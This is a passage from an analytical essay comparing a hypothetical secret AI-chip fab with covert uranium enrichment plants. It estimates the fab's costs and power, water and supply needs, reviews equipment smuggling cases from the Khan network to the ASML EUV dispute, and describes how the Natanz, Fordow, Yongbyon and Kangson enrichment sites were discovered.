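All this is expensive for so few wafers. From fiscal 2022 to 2025, while Rapidus built the pilot line, Japan's economy ministry, METI, set funding ceilings for the company totalling about ¥1.6 trillion, or roughly $10 billion. At Epoch AI's median price of $17,500 for a 5-nanometre wafer, an ordinary TSMC customer would pay about $58 million a year for the wafers for 100,000 processors. Making fewer wafers would not reduce the investment much. The Rapidus plan published by METI allots about ¥2.6 trillion to research and development for the 2-nanometre generation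 and ¥1.6 trillion to equipping it for volume production. A state whose engineers already run such a process could avoid most of the research and development spending, but a newcomer could not.

A fab like this would also make far more than the smaller target of 100,000 processors. At a yield of 50 percent, 6,000 wafers a month would provide more than 2 million H100-class processors a year. In practice, raising the target to 1 million barely affects the size of the plant. An inspector who finds a working leading-edge line should assume that it could make 1 million with a good yield.

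### Power and water

NIST expects each fab in Phoenix to use 2.85 gigawatt-hours of electricity a day at full production. That averages 119 megawatts, which is what nearly 100,000 American homes use. At 25,000 wafers a month, each wafer takes about 3.5 megawatt-hours.

Multiplying this by the wafers needed gives an average of 1.3 megawatts for the smaller target and 13 megawatts for the larger. The first figure is certainly too low, because the fans, chillers, pumps and vacuum systems run even when there are no wafers to process, and many tools draw nearly as much power idle as they do working. Power per square metre of cleanroom is a better guide for a small fab. NIST records that TSMC is copying Fab 18 as closely as it can in Phoenix, so 119 megawatts over 58,000 square metres, or about 2 kilowatts per square metre, is a reasonable rate. At that rate, a cleanroom of 6,000 to 10,000 square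 metres would draw 12 to 20 megawatts. A thinly equipped one would use less, so the minimum fab probably draws between several megawatts and 20.

The processors would need more electricity than the fab that made them. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts, so a year's output at the smaller target would draw about 100 megawatts. A state that hid the fab would still have to find another 100 megawatts for its data centres each year to run the new chips.

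Water use is also high. The first fab in Phoenix will take 4.75 million gallons of city water a day, or about 18,000 cubic metres, and return about four fifths of it as waste water. TSMC plans a treatment plant that would let the site recycle 95 percent or more. Without that plant, the fab uses about 22 cubic metres per wafer. At that rate, the smaller target would use 200 cubic metres a day and the larger 2,000. As with electricity, the figure for the smaller target is a lower bound.

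### The memory fab and the packaging plant

The memory takes more wafers than the processor. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM, which requires 40 memory dies of 2 gigabytes each. Epoch AI uses a standard stack footprint of 11 by 11 millimetres, and about 500 dies of that size fit on a wafer. If half of them are usable after manufacturing and stacking, each wafer supplies about six processors. The smaller target then needs around 1,300 memory wafers a month, nearly five times the number for the processors. Patel's figures for Rubin, Nvidia's newer generation of AI chips, give a lower ratio of close to three, with 170,000 memory wafers and 61,000 logic wafers for one gigawatt of data-centre capacity.

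Recent memory processes can also require EUV scanners. Subtracting the exposures for logic wafers from Patel's total of about 2 million per gigawatt leaves roughly five for each memory wafer. If the hidden memory fab used such a process, the smaller target would still need less than a quarter of one scanner's time for logic and memory combined, though separate logic and memory fabs would each need a scanner. The larger target would need a little over two scanners instead of one. A state could avoid this requirement by accepting slower or less dense memory, since memory makers produced earlier generations with DUV scanners alone.

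A state could also use memory made elsewhere, just as a state with a stock of enriched uranium needs far fewer centrifuges. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Chinese buyers received about 7 million stacks of HBM from Samsung in December 2024, just before American export controls took effect. If these were mostly 16-gigabyte stacks, as Epoch AI assumes, five would match the memory capacity of an H100, and that month's shipments would be enough for 1.4 million processors, though the memory was older and slower. An estimate that assumes a hidden memory fab may therefore overstate what a state with stockpiled memory has to build.

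Packaging is the smallest of the three tasks. A packaging wafer holds perhaps 25 to 30 assemblies of one processor and its memory, so the smaller target needs around 300 of these wafers a month. TSMC could process 65,000 to 75,000 a month at the end of 2025, according to industry figures that Epoch AI collected. Patel says this kind of packaging is much simpler than making the chips. It can also fit inside an existing factory. Rapidus (2024) announced that it would put its packaging research line in a cleanroom at a Seiko Epson plant next to its own site.

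Missing supplies would nevertheless be easiest to notice in memory and packaging. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90 percent of the world's HBM and advanced packaging by value, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic wafers. Phones and other products used most of the remaining wafers. A few hundred diverted logic wafers could go unnoticed among those orders, but large diversions of memory would have left a customer short.

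### The footprints compared

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that covert fabs are infeasible because of their size and complexity. Floor area is a weak reason, because many warehouses and ordinary factories are larger than 10,000 square metres. Complexity is a better one, because a fab needs about 200 machines of many kinds, about 1,000 trained people and a source of memory chips, and reducing its output removes almost none of these requirements.

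The table compares the estimates with the enrichment plant described earlier, which makes one significant quantity a year from natural uranium. The figures for the commercial fab assume it makes only H100-class processors, at a yield of 50 percent.

| | Minimum fab | Large commercial fab | Enrichment plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly output | 100,000 processors, with capacity for many more | About 9 million processors | 27.8 kg of uranium at 90 percent |
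| Material processed | 280 wafers a month | 25,000 wafers a month | About 6 tonnes of uranium a year |
| Main machines | About 200 tools of many kinds, including at least one EUV scanner | About 8 EUV scanners and the rest of the line | 1,070 to 2,140 early centrifuges |
| Cleanroom or centrifuge hall | 6,000 to 10,000 m² | 58,000 m² | 500 to 2,100 m² |
| Average power | Several megawatts to 20 MW | 119 MW | 0.03 to 0.34 MW |
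| Water | More than 200 m³ a day | 18,000 m³ a day | Mainly for cooling |
| Staff | About 1,000 | About 1,100 | Several hundred for a whole weapons programme |
| Other plants or supplies | 1,300 memory wafers and 300 packaging wafers a month | About 90 times as much memory and packaging | Uranium hexafluoride and a metal workshop |

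## Tracing the equipment: centrifuge parts and chipmaking tools

Each purchase of equipment for a secret plant gives outsiders a chance to notice the project before there is a building to look for. An enrichment plant mostly needs parts for one kind of machine, the centrifuge, while a fab needs many kinds of tools. Smugglers have supplied both industries, and investigators have worked out in some detail how they operated and what exposed them.

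### How A. Q. Khan's network supplied Libya

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, the European enrichment company. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and a good knowledge of which European firms made the parts. For about a decade he bought parts mainly for Pakistan. From 1987 his network also sold to Iran, and later to North Korea and Libya.

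Libya wanted a whole enrichment plant. According to the IAEA's investigation, the network delivered 20 assembled first-generation centrifuges in 1997, with parts for about 200 more. In 2000 Libya ordered 10,000 machines of a more powerful type. Glaser gives an output of 5 SWU a year per machine for that generation, so the full order would have produced 50,000 SWU a year, enough to make about nine significant quantities annually from natural uranium.

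The network divided this order among workshops in several countries. B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, organised much of the work and used a computer company there as a front. In Malaysia, a precision-engineering firm called Scope made 14 kinds of part under a contract worth about $3.4 million. Scope sent four consignments to Dubai between December 2002 and August 2003. Malaysian police reported in February 2004 that the firm had believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Workshops in Turkey supplied motors and electrical equipment. A South African company built the pipework to feed gas into the cascades and draw it out, and Swiss and German engineers supervised parts of the production.

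Goods bound for Libya went through Dubai. They arrived there as ordinary imports for a local trading company and left with new paperwork, so neither the supplier nor the customs officers at the port of origin had any reason to suspect that Libya was the destination.

The last Malaysian consignment left Dubai for Libya on the BBC China, a German-owned cargo ship. American and British intelligence services were following it. At their request, the German authorities had the owner divert the ship to Taranto in southern Italy, where officials removed five containers of centrifuge parts in early October 2003. Libya had been talking secretly to Britain and the United States about its weapons since March, and it publicly gave up the programme on 19 December.

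Even with good intelligence about the ship, the searchers missed another container of centrifuge parts. It stayed on board and reached Libya in March 2004, where the government reported it to the inspectors. The South African pipework never left the country. Police there found it in September 2004, packed in 11 shipping containers.

### What gave the network away

When officials stopped the BBC China, the network had been supplying Libya for about six years and selling abroad for about 16. The decisive information came from insiders. George Tenet, then CIA director, said in February 2004 that American spies had penetrated the network over several years. Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer who supervised production at Scope, later said on Swiss television that he had tipped off the Americans about the shipment.

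The Butler review, a British inquiry into intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, reported in 2004 that officials had suspected by April 2000 that the network was supplying enrichment equipment to Libya. By September they knew it was preparing to mass-produce parts. Western governments waited three more years to act, partly because they would have learned less about the other suppliers and customers if they had made arrests early.

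Pakistan's purchases had given an earlier warning, when A. Q. Khan was still buying for the country. In 1978 a British manufacturer was filling an order for inverters, power supplies that can run electric motors at very high speeds. The customer said they were for a textile mill. Britain's own centrifuge programme used similar inverters, and a member of Parliament asked the government about the sale. Britain then restricted exports of inverters, but the manufacturer had already shipped some, and Pakistan began buying the components and assembling its own.

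Another warning came in April 2003, when German authorities traced 22 tonnes of strong aluminium tubes to a ship that had left Hamburg. They had the cargo unloaded in Egypt. The exporter had named a Chinese aircraft manufacturer as the end user, but the tubes were for North Korea and matched a part of a Urenco centrifuge.

In both cases, the buyer had asked for something with few other uses at that size or quality. Many of the parts for Libya were less distinctive. Scope bought about 300 tonnes of aluminium from the Singapore branch of a German metals dealer, apparently without arousing suspicion. Treating every such order as suspicious also leads to mistakes. In 2001 the CIA took Iraq's orders for aluminium tubes as evidence of a centrifuge programme, but after the 2003 invasion American inspectors concluded that the tubes were for artillery rockets.

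Libya also had trouble getting the parts that were hardest to make. It received two complete centrifuges of the newer type and many casings and other components, but no rotors (the parts that spin) beyond those in the two complete machines. The network had delivered much of the plant by weight, but nothing that could enrich uranium on the planned scale.

### Chip tools for the Soviet bloc

Soviet buyers used much the same methods to equip chip factories. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted exports of advanced equipment to communist countries through a committee called CoCom. The CIA estimated in 1982 that, over more than a decade, the Soviet bloc had still acquired hundreds of pieces of Western chipmaking equipment worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

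Werner Bruchhausen, a West German businessman, ran one of the best-documented supply lines. Between about 1977 and 1980, companies he controlled in California bought roughly $10 million worth of equipment, much of it for making and testing chips. His associates there told the manufacturers that the machines would stay in the United States, then exported them to West Germany under false descriptions. His companies in Europe sent them on to the Soviet Union.

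Anonymous letters had accused the companies by 1978, according to evidence given to a US Senate subcommittee in 1982, but the Commerce Department gave the letters little weight. Customs agents eventually opened one consignment, replaced the machines with sand and let the crates continue to Moscow. Two of Bruchhausen's associates went to prison, and the United States later extradited and tried him. In 1992 an appeals court overturned his fraud conviction because the manufacturers had received the full price. It held that their wish to control where the machines went was not property he could have taken. A supplier in this position loses no money when a customer lies about the destination, so it has little commercial reason to check.

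The Soviet Union obtained the machines but never caught up. The historian Chris Miller argues in *Chip War* (2022) that copying kept its industry behind, because Western firms had moved on by the time Soviet engineers mastered a process. Stolen tools also came without the maker's engineers or a dependable supply of spare parts. This history is reassuring about a state trying to keep pace with the leading edge, but less so about a secret fab, which would only need to make a fixed number of chips of a known design.

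### Recent cases

In the best-documented chipmaking-tool case so far, the exporter was the American toolmaker Applied Materials rather than a smuggler. In December 2020 the US government put SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, on its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to sell it controlled American goods. Applied Materials then sent ion implanters, the machines that embed atoms in silicon, from a factory in Massachusetts to its South Korean subsidiary for assembly, and the subsidiary shipped them to SMIC. The Commerce Department counted 56 unlicensed shipments in 2021 and 2022, worth about $126 million, and the company agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million to settle the case.

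The seller and the customer were both known, so this was a failure to apply the rules. A tracing system with access to the company's records could have found the tools in an afternoon. But the settlement came more than three years after the last of these shipments, when the tools were already in China.

The US House Select Committee on the CCP, which studies competition with China, described several wider gaps in 2026. Its finding about shell companies concerns orders for chips, not chipmaking tools. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, had TSMC make nearly three million processor dies as if they were its own product and diverted them to Huawei, which was under American sanctions. Researchers discovered this in October 2024, when they found one of the dies inside a Huawei AI processor.

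Huawei's 910C processor combines two such dies, and the committee notes that it is generally considered comparable to an H100. If Huawei could find enough memory, the order would supply well over a million processors, more than a hidden fab meeting the 100,000-a-year target would make in a decade. Huawei got the dies from an open, well-known fab by letting another company place the order.

The House Select Committee on the CCP finds that American officials can rarely confirm where a chipmaking tool is once it has entered China. Inspections need permission from the Chinese authorities, can take weeks or months to arrange and take place under escort. The committee cites a Financial Times report that Chinese fabs had improved older ASML DUV scanners, using second-hand parts and engineers from outside firms, enough to sustain 7-nanometre production of phone and AI chips without any new restricted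 machines. This report is the committee's only evidence on resale, and it concerns parts more than whole scanners.

The committee also describes a timing problem. Huali, a Chinese manufacturer, is reportedly preparing a 7-nanometre line in Shanghai but is not on the Entity List. If governments wait to restrict the fab until they all accept that it is advanced, Huali may already have bought all its tools. The toolmaker ASML (2025) told a Dutch television programme in a written reply that it cannot judge which Chinese chipmakers should come under export controls, and that national security is a matter for governments.

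### The dispute over an EUV scanner

In June 2026 the US government and ASML argued openly about whether anyone could lose track of a scanner. Bloomberg reported that Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had told senior ASML executives in a series of meetings that one of the company's EUV scanners might have reached China. This would have been a serious breach, since the United States had been pressing the Dutch government since 2019 to block such exports.

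In a second, narrower allegation, American officials told Bloomberg that they had evidence of ASML shipping EUV-related components and transport equipment to China (Loizos, 2026, *The US says ASML’s top chip tool may be in China*). They refused to show the evidence to Bloomberg and apparently also to ASML. The Commerce Department did not answer when asked if it had evidence of an actual scanner in China.

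ASML denied both allegations. It told Reuters that it had never shipped China an EUV machine, or any component, module or equipment "specially designed to be used in an EUV machine", according to Shah, Dey and Peverieri, in *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*. Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped* describes an internal ASML presentation that listed 314 EUV scanners operating worldwide and 26 retired, none of them in China. SMIC once bought an EUV scanner, but it is still in the Netherlands.

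Besides pointing to the list, ASML says that its scanners communicate with it continuously, so it would notice an interruption or unusual activity. It also says that a customer cannot take a scanner apart, move it and reinstall it without ASML's help. Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, had told Loizos some weeks earlier that every EUV scanner was either in use by a monitored customer or had been dismantled and returned. He added that ASML keeps its staff in China away from EUV documents and training.

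Outside experts mostly sided with ASML about the complete machine. Liu reported scepticism and even ridicule from industry observers because of the equipment's size and the support it needs. The Economist's *Has China obtained the world’s most important machine?* found that many experts thought it highly unlikely that China had, but some believed components could have reached the country through ASML's suppliers or other third parties. People briefed on the American claim told the magazine that it was "unverified" yet "not unfounded".

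Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, said in early July that the government was not investigating. In *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*, Sjoerdsma (2026) told parliament on 10 July that the authorities act on possible breaches when there is cause, and that there was none at the time. He would not say whether the United States had shared any evidence.

So the public record from those weeks contains no photograph, location or serial number to support the American claim. DutchNews' *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (2026) adds that American officials had voiced similar suspicions before without producing evidence. Their failure to produce evidence is only a weak sign that they have none. Western governments kept what they knew about Fordow secret until 2009, and they were right about it. But they were equally confident that Iraq's aluminium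 tubes were meant for centrifuges, and they were wrong.

ASML's count is better evidence because others could check it. If all 314 working scanners are where the company says they are, a complete ASML machine in China could only have come from the 26 retired ones or from parts. Nearly all of the fabs that use the scanners are in countries friendly to the United States, and a team with the serial numbers could visit every one in a few months. Nobody has announced such a check, so the count still rests on the word of a company with a great deal to lose. Loizos argues that having so much to lose makes deliberate wrongdoing by ASML less likely, since the company expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue from permitted sales to China and would be risking it for a single illegal sale.

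The narrower allegation is harder to settle because ASML's denial covers only its own shipments of specially designed parts. General-purpose parts that also fit an EUV scanner, or parts from another company, could have reached China without making the denial false.

### What can be accounted for

EUV scanners are unusually easy to track, for three reasons. ASML is the only maker, so its records include every machine ever sold. There are only 340 so far, with about 70 more each year by Patel's estimate. The machines also need ongoing service from ASML. In the second quarter of 2026, ASML earned €2.76 billion from servicing and upgrading installed machines of all types, according to the news aggregator Gondola (2026). That was about 30 percent of the €9.3 billion in total sales reported in ASML's *Q2 2026 financial results* (2026).

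ASML's servicing makes EUV scanners easier to trace. A scanner without the company's support will probably soon stop working well, and supported scanners have ASML engineers on site. The Economist reports that these engineers also handle the components ASML ships to customers' fabs. Only the IAEA has a comparable reason to keep visiting a centrifuge plant.

Chipmaking materials could be tracked as well as equipment. The policy study *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Saif Khan, 2021) lists the inputs to advanced chips that only the United States and its allies could then supply. Besides scanners, the list includes masks and photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings on the wafer. A fab buys these for as long as it runs. Tracking them would be similar to the closer monitoring of uranium feed that Wood and colleagues proposed.

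The accounting is much weaker for components. ASML buys many of an EUV scanner's parts from other firms, whose sales do not appear in ASML's list of machines. A few of these parts are as rare as the scanner, such as the mirrors, which only the German company Zeiss supplies. Others are pumps, valves and electronics with many ordinary uses, and a customs officer looking at one would have no more evidence of its purpose than the officers who cleared Scope's parts for Dubai. Reuters has reported that former ASML engineers built a prototype scanner in Shenzhen, partly with parts salvaged from older machines, although Tom's Hardware thinks it impossible to build a scanner from spare or scrap parts.

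*DUV scanners* are also harder to account for. ASML sold 86 new lithography systems of all types in the second quarter of 2026. At Patel's rate of 70 EUV scanners a year, fewer than 20 of those would have been EUV scanners, and most of the rest used DUV light. The Japanese company Nikon also sells DUV scanners fine enough for advanced chips. Chinese fabs already have hundreds of ASML's DUV scanners. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, China's share of ASML's DUV sales rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 70 percent in 2024, as fabs bought what the rules still allowed.

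The rules have partly tightened since then. The Netherlands extended its controls to some of the better DUV models in September 2023. Techzine's *U.S. concerned about possible ASML EUV leak to China* reports that China's share of ASML's system sales fell from a recent 36 percent to 19 percent in the first quarter of 2026. Sales have not stopped, however. Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026) describes a letter in which the House committee's chairman warned that ASML planned to start shipping certain DUV scanners to China as soon as that autumn.

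Second-hand trade also makes chipmaking tools harder to trace. When a fab sells a scanner or strips it for parts, the maker may no longer know where everything is. The upgraded scanners in the Financial Times report show that other firms can also do some of the servicing, in which case the maker no longer sees the machine regularly. Losing track of an EUV scanner would be alarming, but for DUV scanners it is a normal result of the trade in used equipment.

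American lawmakers introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026 to close some of these gaps. It would ban sales of the most important tools to anyone in China and restrict the servicing of machines already there. A countrywide ban would be simpler to enforce than one on named companies, because inspectors would no longer have to establish which Chinese fab had received a tool. The House committee credits countrywide controls with keeping EUV scanners out of China.

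The servicing ban would make it harder for restricted fabs to keep their scanners running, because they would lose parts and software updates. It would also end visits by ASML's engineers, leaving nobody outside China with a routine way of knowing whether a scanner was still in the building where ASML had installed it. The committee does not discuss this trade-off. An analyst worried mainly about the number of chips might accept losing the visits, but one worried about an undeclared fab would want them to continue.

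### The two trades compared

The table sets the trade in centrifuge parts beside the trade in EUV scanners and the much larger trade in other chip tools.

| | Centrifuge parts | EUV scanners | DUV scanners and other chip tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Many workshops can make most parts, and few can make rotors | One | A few foreign firms for each kind of tool, and a growing number of Chinese ones |
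| Size | Fit in ordinary crates and containers | About 180 tonnes, carried on several cargo planes | Large machines, but usually much easier to ship than an EUV scanner |
| Substitutes | A buyer can change materials, order components or make the part | None on the market, though DUV scanners can do some of the same work more slowly | Older or upgraded models, and Chinese tools for some steps |
| Service after sale | Little from the supplier | Constant, and only from ASML | Regular, but other firms can do part of it |
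| Legal trade | Very small for centrifuges, very large for similar metals and machine parts | About 70 machines a year, none to China | $38 billion in Chinese spending with major foreign toolmakers in 2024 |

The last row may matter most. The 56 Applied Materials shipments were worth about a third of 1 percent of what Chinese buyers spent with the large foreign toolmakers in 2024 alone. The House committee had found in an earlier investigation that five Chinese companies already under American restrictions were among those toolmakers' biggest customers between 2022 and 2024. Anyone looking for forbidden purchases has to pick out a few machines from thousands of similar, legal ones.

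Chinese chipmakers now buy some of their equipment from domestic manufacturers. Saif Khan reported in 2021 that only 8 percent of an initial round of Chinese chip subsidies had gone to makers of tools and materials. But according to press reports cited by the House Select Committee on the CCP, Chinese-made tools accounted for 25 percent of the chipmaking equipment used in China in 2024 and 35 percent in 2025, mostly in etching, deposition and cleaning. Foreign customs records won't show these machines, so outsiders would need sources inside China to learn where they went.

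### Does the Khan precedent support optimism?

A pessimist can point out that A. Q. Khan also started with technology that only a few organisations possessed. Urenco's designs were secret, and its members controlled their exports. But Khan worked for a subcontractor, and once he had the drawings and a list of suppliers, he could have other people make the parts. ASML has had thefts too. DutchNews mentions that a US court found in 2018 that a competitor founded by former staff had stolen company secrets. A tracer who watches only for complete scanners could therefore miss someone who has stolen the designs and is ordering parts.

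Copying a centrifuge was much easier than copying an EUV machine. A. Q. Khan later claimed that Pakistan first enriched uranium in 1978, about two years after he began work there. By Fouquet's account, ASML needed 20 years to solve the problem of generating EUV light alone, although 80 percent of the machine already existed from earlier work. But even centrifuges were too difficult for Libya, which paid for designs, parts and advice and still had no working plant after six years.

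If each recognisable purchase independently had a 2 percent chance of alerting somebody, a buyer whose 200 fab tools were all recognisable would have just under a 2 percent chance of completing the list unnoticed (0.98²⁰⁰). If only ten were recognisable, the chance would be 82 percent. The risk per purchase is invented, and real purchases are not independent, since a single informer can expose them all. Still, the result depends far more on how many items look suspicious than on how many machines the plant contains. Libya's network kept the number of suspicious items low by ordering plain parts from firms that did not know what they were making, and a Chinese chipmaker can keep it low by buying legally.

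How easily the equipment can be traced depends on the buyer. A state with no chip industry would stand out from its first order, since almost nobody there buys ion implanters or photoresist. It would also need an EUV scanner, or many years of practice at making dense chips without one. Tracing its purchases would be easier in nearly every respect than tracing Libya's purchases from the Khan network, so that precedent is reassuring for anyone trying to detect a secret fab in such a state.

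A state with a large chip industry already owns most of the tools. It could move a few DUV scanners and some domestic etching machines from an open fab to a hidden one without buying anything abroad, so suppliers and customs offices would have nothing to report. If the state needed an EUV scanner and had none, its attempt to get one would still be the best clue. If it already had some or could manage without them, the search would depend on people inside the industry, just as insiders provided the decisive information about Libya.

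## Looking for the building: enrichment plants that were found or missed

A searcher who has missed the purchases can still look for the building. According to the National Academies study, this works well for gaseous diffusion plants, which are enormous, and for plutonium reactors, which give off waste heat that infrared sensors on satellites can detect. But the study describes even a fairly large centrifuge plant as similar to many ordinary commercial and industrial buildings.

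Centrifuges need a level floor, a roof, steady electricity and some cooling, as do the machines in a textile mill. A centrifuge hall does not need tall chimneys or frequent deliveries, so once the roof is on, a satellite picture may show little more than a rectangular building and a car park.

Pictures taken during construction are more useful because, before the roof goes on, an analyst can see the foundations, columns and inner walls and compare them with those of other plants. Tunnelling leaves heaps of rock and new roads to the entrances. Fences, guard posts and anti-aircraft guns show that the owner values whatever is inside. These clues can make a known site suspicious, but they rarely establish what it is for. In each of the four best-known cases, somebody had to tell the public where the plant was or what it was for.

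### Natanz, 2002

Iran began building an enrichment plant at Natanz, in the centre of the country, around 2000. On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, told reporters in Washington about two secret nuclear sites, one of them at Natanz. The group had the right location but described the plant as a factory for reactor fuel.

Analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security, a private research group, then obtained commercial satellite pictures of the area. The pictures showed an open pit containing two huge, thick-walled halls that the builders evidently meant to bury. The analysts concluded in December that the site was probably a centrifuge plant. IAEA inspectors visited in February 2003 and found a pilot plant with about 160 assembled centrifuges, next to underground halls with room for about 50,000.

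The exiles revealed the site's location, but the pictures corrected their account of its purpose. It is still unclear how the exiles knew about the site. Some accounts trace their information to a foreign intelligence service, and Western agencies were reportedly already watching the site. It stayed secret from the public for about two years, and probably for less time from those agencies.

Iran may not have missed a deadline by staying silent. Under the older safeguards rule it then followed, a state normally had to submit a plant's design at least 180 days before nuclear material arrived. In 2003 Iran accepted the stricter rule, now standard, that a state must declare a plant when it decides to build it.

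### Fordow, 2009

Once inspectors were at Natanz, American intelligence officers expected any attempt to make weapons material to happen somewhere else. They looked for a second secret plant, according to the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009), and found one under a mountain near Qom.

Sources disagree on when construction began. Iran's nuclear chief, Ali Akbar Salehi, said that his agency had taken over a military ammunition dump in 2008 (Global Issues, *New Doubt Cast on U.S. Claim Qom Plant is Illicit*, 2009). According to a 2019 monograph from the Washington think tank FDD, the Iranian archive that Israel seized suggests that work began as early as 2002. The IAEA reported in November 2009 that satellite pictures showed construction between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. These dates are consistent if Iran started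 the tunnels for its early weapons programme, stopped when it shelved that programme, and later returned to finish the plant.

American officials had studied the site since at least 2004, according to the International Reporting Project's *Iranian site prompts U.S. to rethink assessment*. A missile base in the same mountains was already full of tunnels and bunkers for storing rockets, so another tunnel entrance did not stand out. Paul Brannan, an imagery specialist, later reviewed pictures from 2004 and 2005 and judged that the site had originally been a military tunnel facility, not a uranium plant.

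The officials who briefed reporters in 2009 would not say which country had discovered the plant, or when, but one said they had had information about its purpose "from the very beginning". A picture of an unfinished tunnel could hardly have shown that purpose, so they probably had a human source or intercepted communications as well. They kept quiet for several years because a facility at an early stage "could have multiple uses", and waited until the construction matched what they had been told.

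Their confidence grew in 2009, when Iran was installing the infrastructure for centrifuges, according to American talking points in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Public Points for Qom Disclosure*. According to the same document, only the most senior officials of Iran's atomic energy organisation knew about the site. The United States, Britain and France briefed the IAEA that September, after Iran had sent the agency a short, vague letter about a new pilot plant.

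The public therefore did not know about Fordow until about seven years after digging first began, or three years after the restart. Commercial pictures of the site existed for much of that time, but apparently no outside analyst had publicly recognised it as an enrichment plant. After the announcement, the Federation of American Scientists was still discussing exactly where it was.

Analysts also have to sort through tips from human sources. An Iranian exile group named other secret nuclear sites at about the same time. The State Department told its embassies that it did not believe any of these was the Qom plant, according to a cable published by the New Zealand news site Scoop.

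### Yongbyon, 2010

North Korea revealed its first centrifuge hall by choice. On 12 November 2010 it took three visitors from Stanford University to a new plant at Yongbyon, its main nuclear complex. One of them, Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, described a modern, small industrial-scale plant in *A Return Trip to North Korea’s Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (2010). The visitors saw about 2,000 centrifuges from an upstairs control room. The following month, Hecker wrote that he was not surprised that North Korea had an enrichment programme, but was stunned by its size and sophistication.

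The hosts said work had begun in April 2009, the month North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors, and had ended a few days before the visit. If so, North Korea kept the plant secret for about 19 months, at a site that foreign governments and private analysts had photographed from above for years.

Little was visible in the pictures because North Korea had reused an existing building. The hall had once housed a workshop that made metal fuel rods, according to the Arms Control Association's *N. Korea Reveals Uranium-Enrichment Plant*. An earlier American visitor had photographed a machine shop there after the lathes were gone, and Arms Control Wonk's *NORK Enrichment Facility* (2010) reprinted the picture. Outsiders therefore knew the building had been empty, but not that North Korea had filled it again. From above, the clearest change was a new blue roof.

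During his visit, Hecker could not confirm that the machines were running. He estimated that the plant could make up to 40 kg of highly enriched uranium a year, which works out at about 4 SWU per machine, a plausible figure for an early design. Many analysts doubted that North Korea had gone from nothing to 2,000 installed centrifuges in 19 months, and suspected that its engineers had practised somewhere else.

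### Kangson, 2018

The leading candidate for that earlier plant was a large hall at Kangson, just outside Pyongyang. The journalist Ankit Panda and analysts at the Middlebury Institute identified it publicly in July 2018. Archived satellite images showed that it was built around 2002, and American officials told Panda they had known about it for more than a decade.

The pictures of Kangson also showed a wall around the site, blocks of flats nearby and a roof where snow melted early, which suggested the building was heated. An enrichment plant would have these features, but so would many other important factories. Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA safeguards, argued in 2020 that the site more likely made centrifuge parts, partly because he could not see the support facilities he expected for handling uranium hexafluoride.

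The dispute lasted until 2024. According to the South Korean newspaper Asia Business Daily, Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told its board that June that workers had started an annex at Kangson in late February and had already finished its exterior. In September, North Korean state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un walking among centrifuges. The IAEA found that the layout in the photographs matched Kangson's main building and the new annex.

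The public did not learn of Kangson for about 16 years, and confirmation took another six. The photographs proved only what the site contained in 2024, so Heinonen may still have been right about its earlier years.

| | Natanz | Fordow | Yongbyon, first hall | Kangson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building began | About 2000 | 2002, with a restart in 2006 | April 2009, inside an existing building | About 2002 |
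| Public learned of it | August 2002 | September 2009 | November 2010 | July 2018 |
| Time hidden from the public | About 2 years | 7 years, or 3 from the restart | 19 months | About 16 years |
| From people or the state | The location, from exiles | The purpose, probably from a secret source | The location and purpose, from the state | The purpose, from American officials and later state photographs |
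| From satellite pictures | The likely purpose and size | The progress of construction | A new roof | The age, size, security and later growth |
| State of the plant when exposed | Unfinished | Unfinished | Just completed, according to the hosts | Probably operating |

Both of Iran's secret plants were discovered before they had enriched any uranium, but North Korea kept both of its plants hidden until they were complete. One likely reason is that Iran had resident inspectors, a large diaspora and an opposition abroad that wanted to embarrass it. North Korea had none of these to the same degree, and it had no inspectors at all after April 2009.

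### Iran since the June 2025 strikes

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites between 13 and 24 June 2025, and the United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. The IAEA withdrew all its inspectors by the end of June.

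A September 2025 agreement on how inspections might resume lasted ten weeks before Iran declared it void. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and the IAEA stopped its remaining verification work (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions*, 2026). Inspectors returned in June, but only to the Bushehr nuclear power station. In November, Grossi told the board that Bushehr was the only site they had inspected in the latest quarter.

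The IAEA now monitors Fordow much as American officials did in 2004, by looking at its entrances from above. CFJC Today's *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* reports that the agency, without access, used commercial pictures to observe activity at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Such pictures can show vehicles at a tunnel, but not whether anyone is enriching uranium inside.

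Iran declared on 12 June 2025 that it had an enrichment plant at Isfahan, before outsiders knew where it was, which is almost the opposite of what happened with Fordow. The IAEA planned to inspect the plant the next day, but the bombing began that day. Diplomats told Reuters they believed the plant was in a tunnel network at Isfahan, but this is unconfirmed. In February 2026 the IAEA offered to examine the design at the site or at an office in Tehran, but by November it had done neither.

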